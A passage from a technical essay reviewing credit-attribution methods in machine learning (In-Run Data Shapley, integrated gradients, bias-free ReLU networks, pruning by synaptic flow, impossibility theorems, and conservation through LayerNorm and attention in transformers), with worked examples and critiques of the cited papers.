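Lowering the learning rate so that the step is ten times shorter cuts the gap by a factor of 100 and the fall in loss by a factor of about ten. The table uses batches in which half the examples are like A and half are like B. Averaging the gradients with a learning rate of 0.2 gives the same step as adding them with a rate of 0.1 did for the batch of two.

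| Examples in the batch | Gap as a share of the fall, learning rate 0.2 | Gap as a share of the fall, learning rate 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −7.8% | −0.7% |
| 20 | −16.7% | −1.4% |
| 200 | −17.5% | −1.5% |

Shorter steps reduce the total gap, even though it takes more of them to cover the same distance. With two examples and a learning rate of 0.02, ten steps lower the loss by 23.7, and their gaps total only −0.16. So the steps must be infinitesimal for the Euler condition to hold, however large or small the individual examples are. In that limit, the first-order credits add up exactly to the total fall in loss. These credits are similar to Aumann–Shapley values, except that the slopes are taken along the model's path through training instead of a straight line.

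This result depends on the baseline. In their 2024 preprint, Wang and colleagues treat the division by n as part of the learning rate, so the divisor stays the same when an example is absent. If the step instead averaged only the gradients present, then to first order, with a learning rate of 0.2, A alone would be worth 20, B alone 40 and both together 30. The marginal contributions would be −10 for A and +10 for B. These sum to zero, as influence functions do, and would still sum to zero with a shorter step.

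### Dot products without the gradients

A gradient has one entry for each parameter, or 124 million for the smallest GPT-2 model. Computing a separate gradient for every example would be slow, because graphics processors work best on a whole batch at once. Wang and colleagues avoid computing these separate gradients with a method they call the ghost dot-product.

In a linear layer, an example's gradient is a table of products between two short lists of numbers. One list, a, holds the layer's inputs, and the other, b, holds the slopes of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The dot product of two such tables is

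$$(a_1 \cdot a_2)(b_1 \cdot b_2).$$

For instance, let $a_1 = (1,2)$, $b_1 = (3,1)$, $a_2 = (2,1)$ and $b_2 = (1,2)$. The tables have entries 3, 1, 6, 2 and 2, 4, 1, 2, whose dot product is 20. The shortcut multiplies $a_1 \cdot a_2 = 4$ by $b_1 \cdot b_2 = 5$ and gives the same 20 without building either table. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it replaces a dot product of a million terms with two of 1,000 terms each. In text, every position has its own $a$ and $b$, and the formula sums over all pairs of positions.

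Training already computes these lists during backpropagation, the backward pass through the network that finds the gradients. The developer adds the validation text to the batch, runs one backward pass and leaves the validation text out of the update. The second-order credits need only one more pass for the whole batch, because H multiplies the same sum of gradients in every example's formula.

On one A100 graphics processor, GPT-2 trained on 76.2 examples per second without credits, 70.5 with first-order credits and 34.4 with second-order credits. Computing each gradient separately reduced the last two speeds to 4.2 and 1.8. The paper describes the shortcut as more than 30 times faster, but these figures give factors of about 17 and 19.

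### Checking the credits

Wang and colleagues compared their formulas with a direct estimate of the Shapley values for a single step of GPT-2 training, using a batch of 16 texts and 1,000 random orders of arrival. At a learning rate of 0.0006, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.99. At 0.005, much higher than usual for this kind of training, the correlation fell to 0.79, as expected, because the approximation relies on short steps. The test shows that the formulas are accurate for one step, but it doesn't compare the credits with the effects of retraining.

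*Local Shapley* (2026) compares In-Run credits with Shapley values estimated by retraining. For a small network that classifies linked scientific papers, it reports a correlation of about 0.35 between the two. The In-Run calculation took two to five minutes, much less time than the method the paper proposes, but agreed less closely with retraining than that method did.

The credits can be useful even when they correlate weakly with retraining. Wang and colleagues trained an image classifier on 1,000 photographs, a tenth of them mislabelled, and tested how well different credits separated the wrong labels from the right ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, In-Run credits scored 0.68 and influence functions 0.65. Retraining-based Shapley values scored only 0.58, even with 1,000 training runs, probably because of noise. Shapley values for a simple nearest-neighbour classifier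 scored highest, at 0.76. In-Run credits were less helpful for choosing a small training set. Training on the 20% of images with the highest credits gave 34% accuracy, against 35% for a random 20%. With 60% of the images, the figures were 54% and 52.5%.

### GPT-2 and the Pile

The main experiments used the Pile, a large public collection of text from sources such as websites, scientific papers and computer code. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 20,000 steps, with 16 text chunks in each step, and credited each chunk for its effect on the loss on the Pile's validation set. About 16% of the chunks had negative second-order credit. Some were clearly bad, such as long runs of meaningless numbers or blank space. Others looked normal and may have been unlike the validation texts.

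The researchers then deleted the chunks with negative credit and trained a new model on the rest. The new model reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps than the original. Filtering with influence functions also helped, but slightly less. Because this test involved retraining, it is good evidence that negative credit identifies a group of texts worth removing, but it doesn't test the size of any one text's credit.

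For a mathematical validation text, papers from arXiv, a repository of scientific preprints, received far more credit than expected from their share of the Pile. General web pages received positive credit in the first few steps, then negative credit, and finally almost none. Wang and colleagues infer that the model learns basic grammar and common knowledge from general text early on, and that this text matters less once the model is learning specialised material.

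Another experiment tested whether a text can earn credit for output that doesn't copy it. The researchers had GPT-4 write less and less similar versions of three training passages. They used each version as the validation text and checked where the original ranked among about 320,000 training chunks. The table also includes BM25, a standard search method that matches words.

| Validation text | Second-order In-Run credit | Influence function | BM25 |
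|---|---|---|---|
| Partly identical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39 | 1.6 |
| Similar topic only | 142 | 292 | 20,917 |

One original was a Wikipedia passage about a Malaysian band recruiting new musicians. The version on a similar topic was a story about a classical violinist who tries jazz. The project page for *Data Shapley in One Training Run* uses such results to argue that owners of training data should get some share of the royalties for generated content even if it doesn't resemble their work.

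The ranks support the claim that influence goes beyond copying, but they don't measure how large a royalty should be, since a passage can rank 142nd out of 320,000 and still deserve a tiny share. Royalties are also difficult in practice because the method needs the validation text before training begins, whereas users generate their stories afterwards. Wang and colleagues suggest saving copies of the model during training and estimating the credits from those, but they warn that the results can depend heavily on which copies the developer saves.

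### Credits for the wrong kind of step

The language models in these experiments were trained with AdamW, but the credits were calculated as if they had been trained with SGD. AdamW is a variant of Adam, which rescales each parameter's update using running averages of past gradients and their squares. The reported credits therefore approximately add up to the falls in loss that SGD steps would have produced from the same points, but not necessarily to the actual fall.

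*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the formula to Adam by holding the running averages from earlier steps fixed. In one Adam run, the resulting credits had a correlation of 0.999 with the actual effects of single-example updates, compared with 0.84 for the SGD formula. Training GPT-2 while computing the new credits ran at 95% of normal speed.

They report a correlation of only 0.11 for the SGD formula in their abstract, but that figure appears to come from comparing credits across separate SGD and Adam runs. They also estimated Shapley values by retraining with each method, found a correlation of 0.06 between the two sets of values, and concluded that the value of data depends on the training method. Noise could explain much of that result, since Wang and Jia found almost no correlation even between runs that differed only in their random seeds.

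Ding and colleagues repeated the paraphrase test with a smaller model and about 1,000 training texts. For a heavy paraphrase, the original ranked 97th on average with the Adam credits and 193rd with the SGD credits. When the validation text partly repeated the original word for word, the original still ranked only 166th with the SGD credits, whereas it had ranked first among 320,000 in the earlier study. The paraphrase results depend a lot on the set-up.

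In another test, Ding and colleagues deleted the 10% of movie-review sentences with the lowest Adam credits and retrained a sentiment classifier. Its accuracy was 88.8%, compared with 87.0% after deleting a random 10%.

Adam also complicates the division of credit. Its running average of earlier gradients would move the parameters even if the current batch were empty. If that average is held fixed, exact Shapley values for the current batch leave this part of the step uncredited. A complete account would have to credit it to the earlier examples.

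### The order of the data

Suppose the one-parameter model trains on two identical examples, one per step, with a learning rate of 0.5. The training and validation losses are both $(w-10)^2/2$, where $w$ is the parameter. The first copy moves the parameter from 0 to 5 and lowers the loss from 50 to 12.5. The second moves it to 7.5 and lowers the loss to about 3.1. If either copy were missing, the parameter would end at 5.

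| | First copy | Second copy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Run credit | 37.5 | 9.4 | 46.9 |
| Rise in final loss if removed | 9.4 | 9.4 | 18.8 |
| Shapley value with retraining | 23.4 | 23.4 | 46.9 |

The In-Run credits add up to the total, but they give one copy four times as much as the other only because it came first. They also don't predict what would happen if a copy were removed. Without the first copy, the second would have had most of the same effect.

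Every step is valued from the parameters that the full dataset produced, so a subset's summed value can differ from the fall in loss from training on that subset alone. Wang and colleagues treat the two as equal, which is too strong. In the example, the second copy's summed value is 9.4, but training on it alone would lower the loss by 37.5.

When each batch contains one example and the model sees each example once, a training run resembles one row in the table of arrival orders used to calculate the Shapley value, with each example credited for what it adds on arrival. Averaging the In-Run credits over many shuffles would give the retraining-based Shapley value if the final loss depended only on which examples the model had seen. In the worked example, this average is 23.4 for each copy. Real training is sensitive to order, so the match would be inexact, and the repeated runs would require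 the extra computation that the method avoids.

The second-order formula does little to reduce the credit given to duplicated examples. Wang and colleagues say that its interaction term lowers an example's credit when the training set contains many copies of it, but the term applies only to copies in the same batch. With 320,000 chunks in random batches of 16, a given pair of copies has about a 1 in 21,000 chance of being in the same batch. If they are in different batches, the earlier copy keeps its full credit.

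An overlapping team developed a method for estimating the effects of removal. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, ask how the final loss would change if an example were missing from one step and training then continued with the same later batches. To first order, the rise in loss from removing example i at step s of a run with T steps is

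$$\eta_s\, g_{\text{val}}(w_T)^\top \Bigl[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k)\Bigr]\, g_i(w_s),$$

where $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss on batch k. The product tracks how later steps change the example's original push. In the two-copy example, the second step halves the first copy's push from 5 to 2.5. Similarly, an early text about quantum computing loses influence if the model later trains on many similar texts.

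Timing affects the two measures differently. In the GPT-2 experiment, average In-Run credits for the mathematical text shrank towards zero over the first 10,000 steps, as each update brought less improvement. Wang, Song and colleagues found that the effects of removal in the language model Pythia-410M were large very early in training, then small for a long time, and rose again towards the end. A text used late in training is followed by fewer texts that could teach the model the same thing, so removing it can matter even if training on it barely reduced the loss.

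Their method also stores a summary of each training example, which developers can compare with any new text after training. That solves the timing problem for royalties, but the method estimates marginal contributions, which needn't add up to the total.

Wang and colleagues defend In-Run Data Shapley by arguing that people usually want to understand the model in use, rather than the average of many models that nobody deployed. Using a single run also means that researchers don't have to decide whether to adjust settings such as the learning rate for smaller datasets, as they would when retraining. Wang and colleagues accept that retraining is better for judging how useful data is to a learning method in general. *f-INE* (2025), a study of influence under random variation in training, agrees that In-Run Data Shapley remains relevant for questions about one specific run.

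This defence works well for diagnosing a model, because the credits show when the loss fell and which examples were in use at the time. It is weaker for paying data owners, because the credits are free of noise only if the order of the data is treated as fixed. If the data were shuffled at random, two owners with identical texts could receive very different payments, and another shuffle could reverse them.

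An example's credit can differ more from the effect of removing it in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own actions. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that removing an example can change the model's later behaviour and therefore the data it collects. *RL-IF* (2026) tests this kind of influence on two simulated robots by retraining without random sets of 4,096 records. Scores that included each record's effects on later training predicted the changes in performance much better than TracIn, a method whose idealised form is the same as first-order In-Run Data Shapley.

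## Networks without bias terms, where neurons add up and layers do not

Test scores rarely meet the strict conditions of Euler's theorem, but one family of neural networks without bias terms meets them exactly. This makes these networks a good place to start dividing credit among a model's parts.

A *neuron* multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the *bias*, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A *layer* is a group of neurons with the same inputs, and its outputs are the inputs of the next layer.

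### Inputs

Take a ReLU network with no biases and double its input. Every weighted sum in the first layer doubles. The ReLU preserves the doubling, because positive sums stay positive and zeros stay zero. The same holds in each later layer, so the output doubles too. Any other positive factor works the same way. The output f is therefore homogeneous of degree 1 in the input x, and Euler's theorem gives

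$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

Each term of this sum is the credit that a method called *input times gradient* gives to one input feature, such as a pixel.

Suppose the inputs are $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$. One hidden neuron computes $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3$, another computes $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1) = 2$, and the output is $\text{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2) = 1$. Near this point the output equals $x_2 - x_1$, so the credits are −1 and 2, which sum to 1. If the output neuron had a bias of 4, the output would be 5 but the credits would still sum to 1, because neither input is credited for the bias. A network with biases is homogeneous of degree 1 in its inputs and biases together, so crediting each bias in the same way restores the sum, but some of the credit then goes to terms that are the same for every input.

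Biases can also make a network's output level off. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 afterwards. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so input times gradient gives x no credit for the rise. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this example to motivate *integrated gradients*, the Aumann–Shapley value with input features as contributors. It averages the slope along the straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies by the change in input. From a baseline of 0 to x = 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2 and x gets a credit of 1/2 × 2 = 1.

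Integrated gradients gives credits that add up with or without biases, but estimating the average gradient takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations. The method also needs gradients that exist along the path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) when both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. Every point on that line is a kink, as in a balanced glove market, so integrated gradients is undefined there.

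A bias-free ReLU network has constant returns, so averaging its gradients along the straight path from a baseline of zero to the input changes nothing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) proved in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that integrated gradients and input times gradient then coincide, so a single gradient calculation is enough. To measure how removing biases affects accuracy, they trained three image classifiers with and without biases on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. A top-5 prediction counts as correct if the right category is among the network's five highest scores.

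| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Difference between the two methods' credits, with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small differences in the last column come from approximating the average numerically. Removing the biases lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 points. Hesse and colleagues were surprised that the drop was so small, and they recommend checking it for each new model. A bias-free network must output zero when its input is zero, which doesn't suit every task, and a baseline of zero gives little credit to features whose values are close to zero.

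Lowering an image's contrast multiplies all its pixel values by the same number. In a homogeneous network, this scales every category's score equally, so their order doesn't change. The bias-free AlexNet was as accurate on faded images as on the originals, whereas the ordinary AlexNet got much worse.

The credits sum exactly to the network's output, but this guarantee doesn't extend to measures of how good that output is. Hentschel (2026), in *Feature Importance for Model Fit*, points out that a nonlinear model's fit to the data isn't a homogeneous function of the inputs. Suppose the right answer is 3 and a bias-free network outputs 1. Its squared error is 4, compared with 9 for an output of zero, so the gain is 5. Applying input times gradient to this gain produces credits that sum to only 4. Hentschel averages the slopes of the error along a line from the baseline, which recovers the full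 5.

Credit for predictions and credit for fit can differ a lot. Hentschel compared the new method's ranking of features with that of SHAP, which computes Shapley values for input features. In one classification example, the correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.86 on clean data to nearly zero as the predictions got worse, although the model hadn't changed.

### Neurons

If a network's output is a weighted sum of its last hidden neurons, dividing credit among those neurons is easy. Suppose three neurons have activations (outputs) of 3, 2 and 4, and the output weights are 2, 1 and −1. The output is 6 + 2 − 4 = 4. Setting a neuron to zero removes only its own term, so the marginal contributions are 6, 2 and −4, which sum to 4. Because the neurons have no synergy, the Euler condition holds even with only three contributors, and each neuron's Shapley value equals its marginal contribution.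 If the baseline is each neuron's average activation instead of zero, the credits change, but they sum to the output minus the average output.

Deeper in the network, other neurons process a neuron's signal before it reaches the output. In the earlier example, the output was ReLU(h₁ − h₂), with h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2. Its slope is 1 with respect to h₁ and −1 with respect to h₂, so gradient times activation gives 3 and −2, which sum to the output of 1. But removing h₁ lowers the output only to 0, because the ReLU turns −2 into 0. Removing h₂ raises the output to 3.

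| | h₁ | h₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Loss from removal | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Shapley value | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Euler's theorem guarantees that the first row, which measures small changes, adds up to 1. The theorem doesn't cover whole removals, which have an Euler gap of −2. Because of constant returns, the first row is also the Aumann–Shapley value. The Shapley value also adds up to 1, but it gives each neuron a different amount of credit than the Aumann–Shapley value does.

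*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) connects the Shapley value to integrated gradients. It divides each input feature's change from the baseline into many small steps and treats every step as a separate contributor in an ordinary Shapley calculation. A feature's credit is the sum over its steps. Belahcen and Mussard prove that, for smooth functions, these credits converge to integrated gradients as the steps get smaller. When many small steps are added in random order, all the features advance at about the same rate. If the function is xy² and both inputs go from 0 to 1, the ordinary Shapley value gives each input 1/2, while the limit gives 1/3 to x and 2/3 to y.

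Sundararajan and colleagues had already shown that the methods disagree on min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. This function describes a market with one left glove and three right gloves, where one contributor owns all three right gloves. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the scarce input, whereas the Shapley value splits it equally between the two inputs. The theorem for smooth functions doesn't cover this case, because the function has a kink where the inputs are equal. But the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3) touches the kink only at its start, and the credits still converge.

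| Steps per input | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shapley value) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Limit (integrated gradients) | 1 | 0 |

Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. For neurons, the choice can depend on the planned intervention. The ordinary Shapley value matches an ablation, because both involve switching neurons off completely. The Aumann–Shapley value is instead built from slight changes to networks in which every neuron in the group is turned down by the same proportion.

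### Layers

Suppose a network has one input, equal to 2. Its two hidden neurons have input weights of 1 and 2, so their activations are 2 and 4. The output weights are 3 and 1, so the output is 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10.

| Weight | Value | Gradient | Weight times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, into neuron 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| First layer, into neuron 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Second layer, out of neuron 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
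| Second layer, out of neuron 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Each layer's credits sum to 10, the whole output, so the two layers together get 20.

Doubling one layer's weights doubles the output if the other layers stay the same, so the output is homogeneous of degree 1 in each layer's weights. By Euler's theorem, each layer's credits then add up to the output. Doubling the weights in all L layers multiplies the output by 2 for each layer, or $2^L$, so the output is homogeneous of degree L in all the weights. The credits for the whole network therefore sum to L times the output, which is 50 times too large in a 50-layer network.

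Removing whole layers gives the same total. Setting one layer's weights to zero makes the output zero, so each layer's marginal contribution is the whole output. The contributions of the L layers add up to L times the output, so the Euler gap is L − 1 times the output. Like the datasets of exam questions and answers, the layers are useless without each other.

Both Shapley methods correct the overcount by giving each layer 1/L of the output. In the random-order calculation, only the last layer added changes the output, and each layer is last in 1/L of the orders. The Aumann–Shapley value divides the Euler credit by the degree, L. In the example, each layer gets 5 and the four weights get 3, 2, 3 and 2.

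These credits add up, but the division among layers is uninformative because every layer in such a network gets an equal share, whatever it has learned. Layers can get different shares with another baseline, such as a layer's average output, or if some signals bypass a layer. The credits of neurons within one layer can still be useful, as long as nobody adds them to another layer's credits.

### Pruning away a whole layer

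In the two-layer example, the weights into and out of neuron 1 each have a score of 6, and those into and out of neuron 2 each have a score of 4. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) proved in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* that this balance holds at every hidden neuron of a ReLU network, whether the gradient is that of the training loss or of any other function of the output. When a neuron has several weights on each side, the incoming scores, including the bias's, have the same total as the outgoing scores.

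The balance follows from a symmetry of the network. Doubling everything that goes into a neuron and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves the output unchanged, so their effects must cancel. Tanaka and colleagues also proved that, without biases, all minimal sets of weights that separate the input from the output have the same total score. Every layer in a simple network is such a set. If there are biases, the scores of a layer's weights reach that total only when added to the scores of the biases in that layer and all later ones.

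These laws explain a failure in *pruning*, which shrinks a network by deleting its least important weights. Some methods score each weight before training by multiplying its value by its gradient, then delete the lowest-scoring weights across the whole network. But if a layer of 100 weights and a layer of 10,000 have the same total score, the average score in the larger layer is a hundred times lower. A single round of heavy pruning can delete the entire larger layer, making the network untrainable. Tanaka and colleagues call this layer collapse. They observed the same relation between layer size and average score in two existing pruning methods that calculate scores slightly differently.

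So the overcount is harmless for ranking weights within a layer, but it misleads when scores are compared across layers, because a low average may only reflect the layer's size.

Tanaka and colleagues' remedy, SynFlow, prunes in many small rounds and recalculates the scores after each one. When a layer shrinks, its total score is divided among fewer weights, so their average score rises and they are less likely to be pruned in the next round. The method needs positive scores, which it calculates without any training data. According to *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit* (2026), it replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds in an input of all ones and uses the sum of the outputs to calculate the gradients. In tests on 12 combinations of models and datasets, SynFlow matched or beat the best existing methods for pruning before training.

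In a follow-up, *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) found a partial collapse at the other end of the size range. Biswas pruned a small network that detects attacks on internet-connected devices and sorts traffic into 34 types, removing from each layer the 80% of its weights with the smallest values. The first layer had only 192 weights, 0.7% of those available for pruning, and 38 survived. That left 46% of the layer's filters with no input.

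Accuracy fell by 16 points, and a score that counts all 34 types equally fell from 0.542 to 0.271. When Biswas left the first layer intact, that score fell by only 0.013. Recalculating the averages that the network uses to rescale its activations, without restoring any weights, cut the original drop to 0.039.

Biswas points out that the law of Tanaka and colleagues covers scores that include gradients, so it doesn't by itself predict what happens when weights are pruned by size. A simpler explanation is enough for this case, since a fifth of a tiny layer is very few weights and every signal has to pass through them.

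### Credits that add up and still mislead

People often use credits to predict what a model would do if something changed. An applicant refused a loan might ask whether a higher income would have helped. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that credits can be useless for such questions even when they add up.

The problem arises even with a single feature. Suppose its baseline is 0 and its actual value is 1. In one model, the output equals the feature. In another, the output rises from 0 to 1.5 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls with a slope of −1, reaching 1 at the actual value. Both outputs rise by 1 overall, so any method whose credits add up to the change in output must give the feature a credit of 1 in both models. Yet increasing the feature slightly from its actual value raises the first model's output and lowers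 the second's.

The theorems extend this to many features and cover every method with two properties, completeness and linearity. *Completeness* means that the credits sum to the output minus the average output at the baseline. *Linearity*, in the sense Bilodeau and colleagues use, means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's credit depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. If the class of possible models is rich enough, every pairing of a behaviour near the input with a credit occurs in some model. In the worst case, therefore, no test based on the credits can distinguish two behaviours more reliably than a coin flip. Raising a feature with positive credit may not raise the output, and a feature with zero credit may still affect it.

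Worst cases might be rare among trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They used the credits to predict whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but were also close to chance on images.

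They recommend instead deciding exactly what to ask and then querying the model directly. For example, a hospital may want to know if an X-ray classifier reacts to a ten-pixel watermark. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with no false alarms, over 90% of cases in which a 5% change to the pixels moves the output by more than 1%.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) underrates the earlier result of Bilodeau and colleagues when it objects that a simple list of credits can't be expected to describe a very complicated function. They need only a few straight pieces for their counterexamples, and they also prove that, for a family of one-variable polynomials, the sign of the credit disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. The theorems in *Sum-of-Parts* are themselves about failures on simple functions, and it proposes giving credit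 to groups of features instead.

Another response is to reject completeness as a requirement. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that completeness, a version of linearity and zero credit for irrelevant features together leave little freedom in how to assign credit. If the model is smooth and a method's credits don't jump when the model changes slightly, the credits must stay close to input times gradient, within a margin that grows with the model's curvature. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because the margin is wide for functions that bend sharply, as the counterexamples do. Taimeskhanov and Garreau would keep only linearity and build the credits from very simple functions. *Prospector Heads* (2024) also gives up completeness, citing the impossibility theorems as a reason.

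Bilodeau and colleagues proved that satisfying completeness and linearity doesn't make a method's credits a reliable guide to the model's behaviour. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the theorems as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so that choosing a method means choosing which requirements to keep. That isn't quite what the theorems show, since integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity.

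How much the credits reveal about a model depends on what else we know about it. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down which functions the model could be. By that standard, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but extra assumptions can make it informative.

The absence of biases is a strong assumption of this kind. In a bias-free ReLU network with a baseline of zero, a feature's credit is its value times the slope, so dividing the credit by a nonzero value gives the exact slope. Without biases, the slopes at an input are the same at half that input, which rules out the model whose output climbs to 1.5 and then falls. The impossibility theorems assume a richer class of models, so they don't apply. But a slope only predicts the effect of small changes. In the example with ReLU(h₁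 − h₂), the first neuron had a credit of 3, but removing it lowered the output by only 1.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) reports a similar mismatch inside a trained model. It applies SHAP to features from a sparse autoencoder, which represents a layer's activity using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The ranking of features by SHAP credit differed from their ranking by measured causal effect. The study covers only one model, one layer and one task.

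## Transformers, where normalisation breaks the sum and freezing restores it

Input times gradient gives credits that sum exactly to the output in a bias-free ReLU network. In a transformer, the kind of network behind almost all current language models, a step called normalisation can make the credits sum to zero whatever the output is.

A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This vector starts as the token's *embedding*, which the model has learned. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so the vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far.

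A transformer alternates between attention layers and feed-forward layers. An attention layer moves information between tokens. Each of its several *heads* takes a weighted average of information from the current token and earlier ones, then adds the result to the current token's running sum. A feed-forward layer consists of neurons and works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model multiplies the running sum by a set of output weights, which gives every possible next token a score called its *logit*.

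Transformers rescale the final running sum to a fixed size, which is called normalising it, before using it to compute the logits. Without this step, each part's direct effect on a logit would be a separate term, and removing the part would remove only that term.

### A function of degree 0

Suppose one part of a model writes 3 into the first entry of the running sum and another part writes 4 into the second, so x = (3, 4). The simplest normalisation divides x by its length, which is 5. If the output is the first entry after this division, it is

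$$f(x) = \frac{x_1}{|x|} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.6.$$

Doubling x also doubles its length, so the output stays at 0.6. The function is therefore homogeneous of degree 0, and by Euler's theorem the gradient credits sum to 0 times the output, which is zero. Influence functions sum to zero for the same reason.

| Method | First part | Second part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
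| Loss from removal | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Shapley value | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Any of these, with the divisor fixed at 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

Removing the first part lowers the output from 0.6 to 0. Removing the second leaves the vector (3, 0), whose length is 3, so the output rises from 0.6 to 1. The two parts' removal effects are therefore 0.6 and −0.4, which sum to 0.2, and the Euler gap is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. With both parts removed, the formula gives 0/0. Real models avoid this by adding a small constant to the divisor, so the Shapley calculation can count the empty set as 0.

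The Aumann–Shapley credits also add up to 0.6, but the method works badly here. As both parts grow together from zero, the output jumps to 0.6 almost at once and stays there. The slopes near the start are very large and give the two credits opposite signs. With a constant of 0.000001 added under the square root when computing the length, the credits are about 3.75 and −3.15. As the constant shrinks, both credits grow in magnitude without limit.

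Fixing the divisor at 5 turns the function into x₁/5, which is linear, so every method gives the same credits and they sum to the output. But the second part gets no credit or blame, although removing it would raise the original function's output from 0.6 to 1.

The same thing happens at the end of a full-sized model. The final running sum is the embedding plus the outputs of all the heads and feed-forward layers, and doubling all of these together barely changes the logits. Their direct gradient credits therefore sum to almost zero, however many parts the model has.

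### Conservative propagation

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) identified where gradient credit is lost. They call a layer *conservative* if the credits of its inputs have the same sum as the credits of its outputs. If every layer is conservative, the credits of the model's inputs add up to its final output.

For LayerNorm, a common form of normalisation that subtracts the average before rescaling, they proved that

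$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \Bigl(1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \operatorname{Var}[x]}\Bigr) \sum_i R(y_i).$$

Here R is gradient times activation, x and y are the values before and after the layer, and ε is the small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, the credits before the layer add up to only one part in 100,000 of the total after it. The individual credits can still be large, as 0.384 and −0.384 were, because they cancel when added.

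Attention heads fail differently. A head's output for token j is a weighted average $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} x_i$. The weights $p_{ij}$ depend on how well a *query* from token j matches a *key* from each token i. Doubling all the inputs doubles the values being averaged, but it also multiplies every match score by four, because a score is the product of a query and a key. Higher scores concentrate the weights on the best matches. For one output, the credits therefore sum to

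$$y_j + 2\operatorname{Cov}_j(q, x),$$

multiplied by the slope of the model's output with respect to $y_j$. The covariance measures whether tokens with higher match scores q also have higher values x. Ali and colleagues state this result for centred inputs, but the doubling argument doesn't need that assumption.

Suppose a head attends to two tokens with values 1 and 0 and gives them weights of 75% and 25%, so its output is 0.75. If the match scores are the query times these values, the query is about 1.1. The first token's credit is then 0.96, the second's is 0 and the query's is 0.21. These sum to 1.16, about 55% more than the output.

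Treating the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants when calculating the credits restores the sum. In the example, the first token then gets 0.75 and the query gets nothing. In code, each frozen quantity needs one extra instruction to stop the gradient from flowing through it. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) notes that the model's predictions don't change, because the rules affect only the backward pass. The paper adds that some smooth activation functions, such as GeLU, also break conservation and need a similar rule.

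Ali and colleagues checked the sums on two models, one that judges the sentiment of film reviews and one that recognises handwritten digits. With freezing, the credits for each model added up to nearly its output, and the small differences were probably due to biases. Without freezing, the sums for the digit model were almost anticorrelated with the output.

They also tested the rankings by restoring the pieces of a fully hidden input, from highest credit to lowest, and recording the model's probability for the right answer. A higher score in the table means that this probability rose sooner.

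| Credits | Film reviews | Emotions in tweets | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.516 | 0.324 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.942 |
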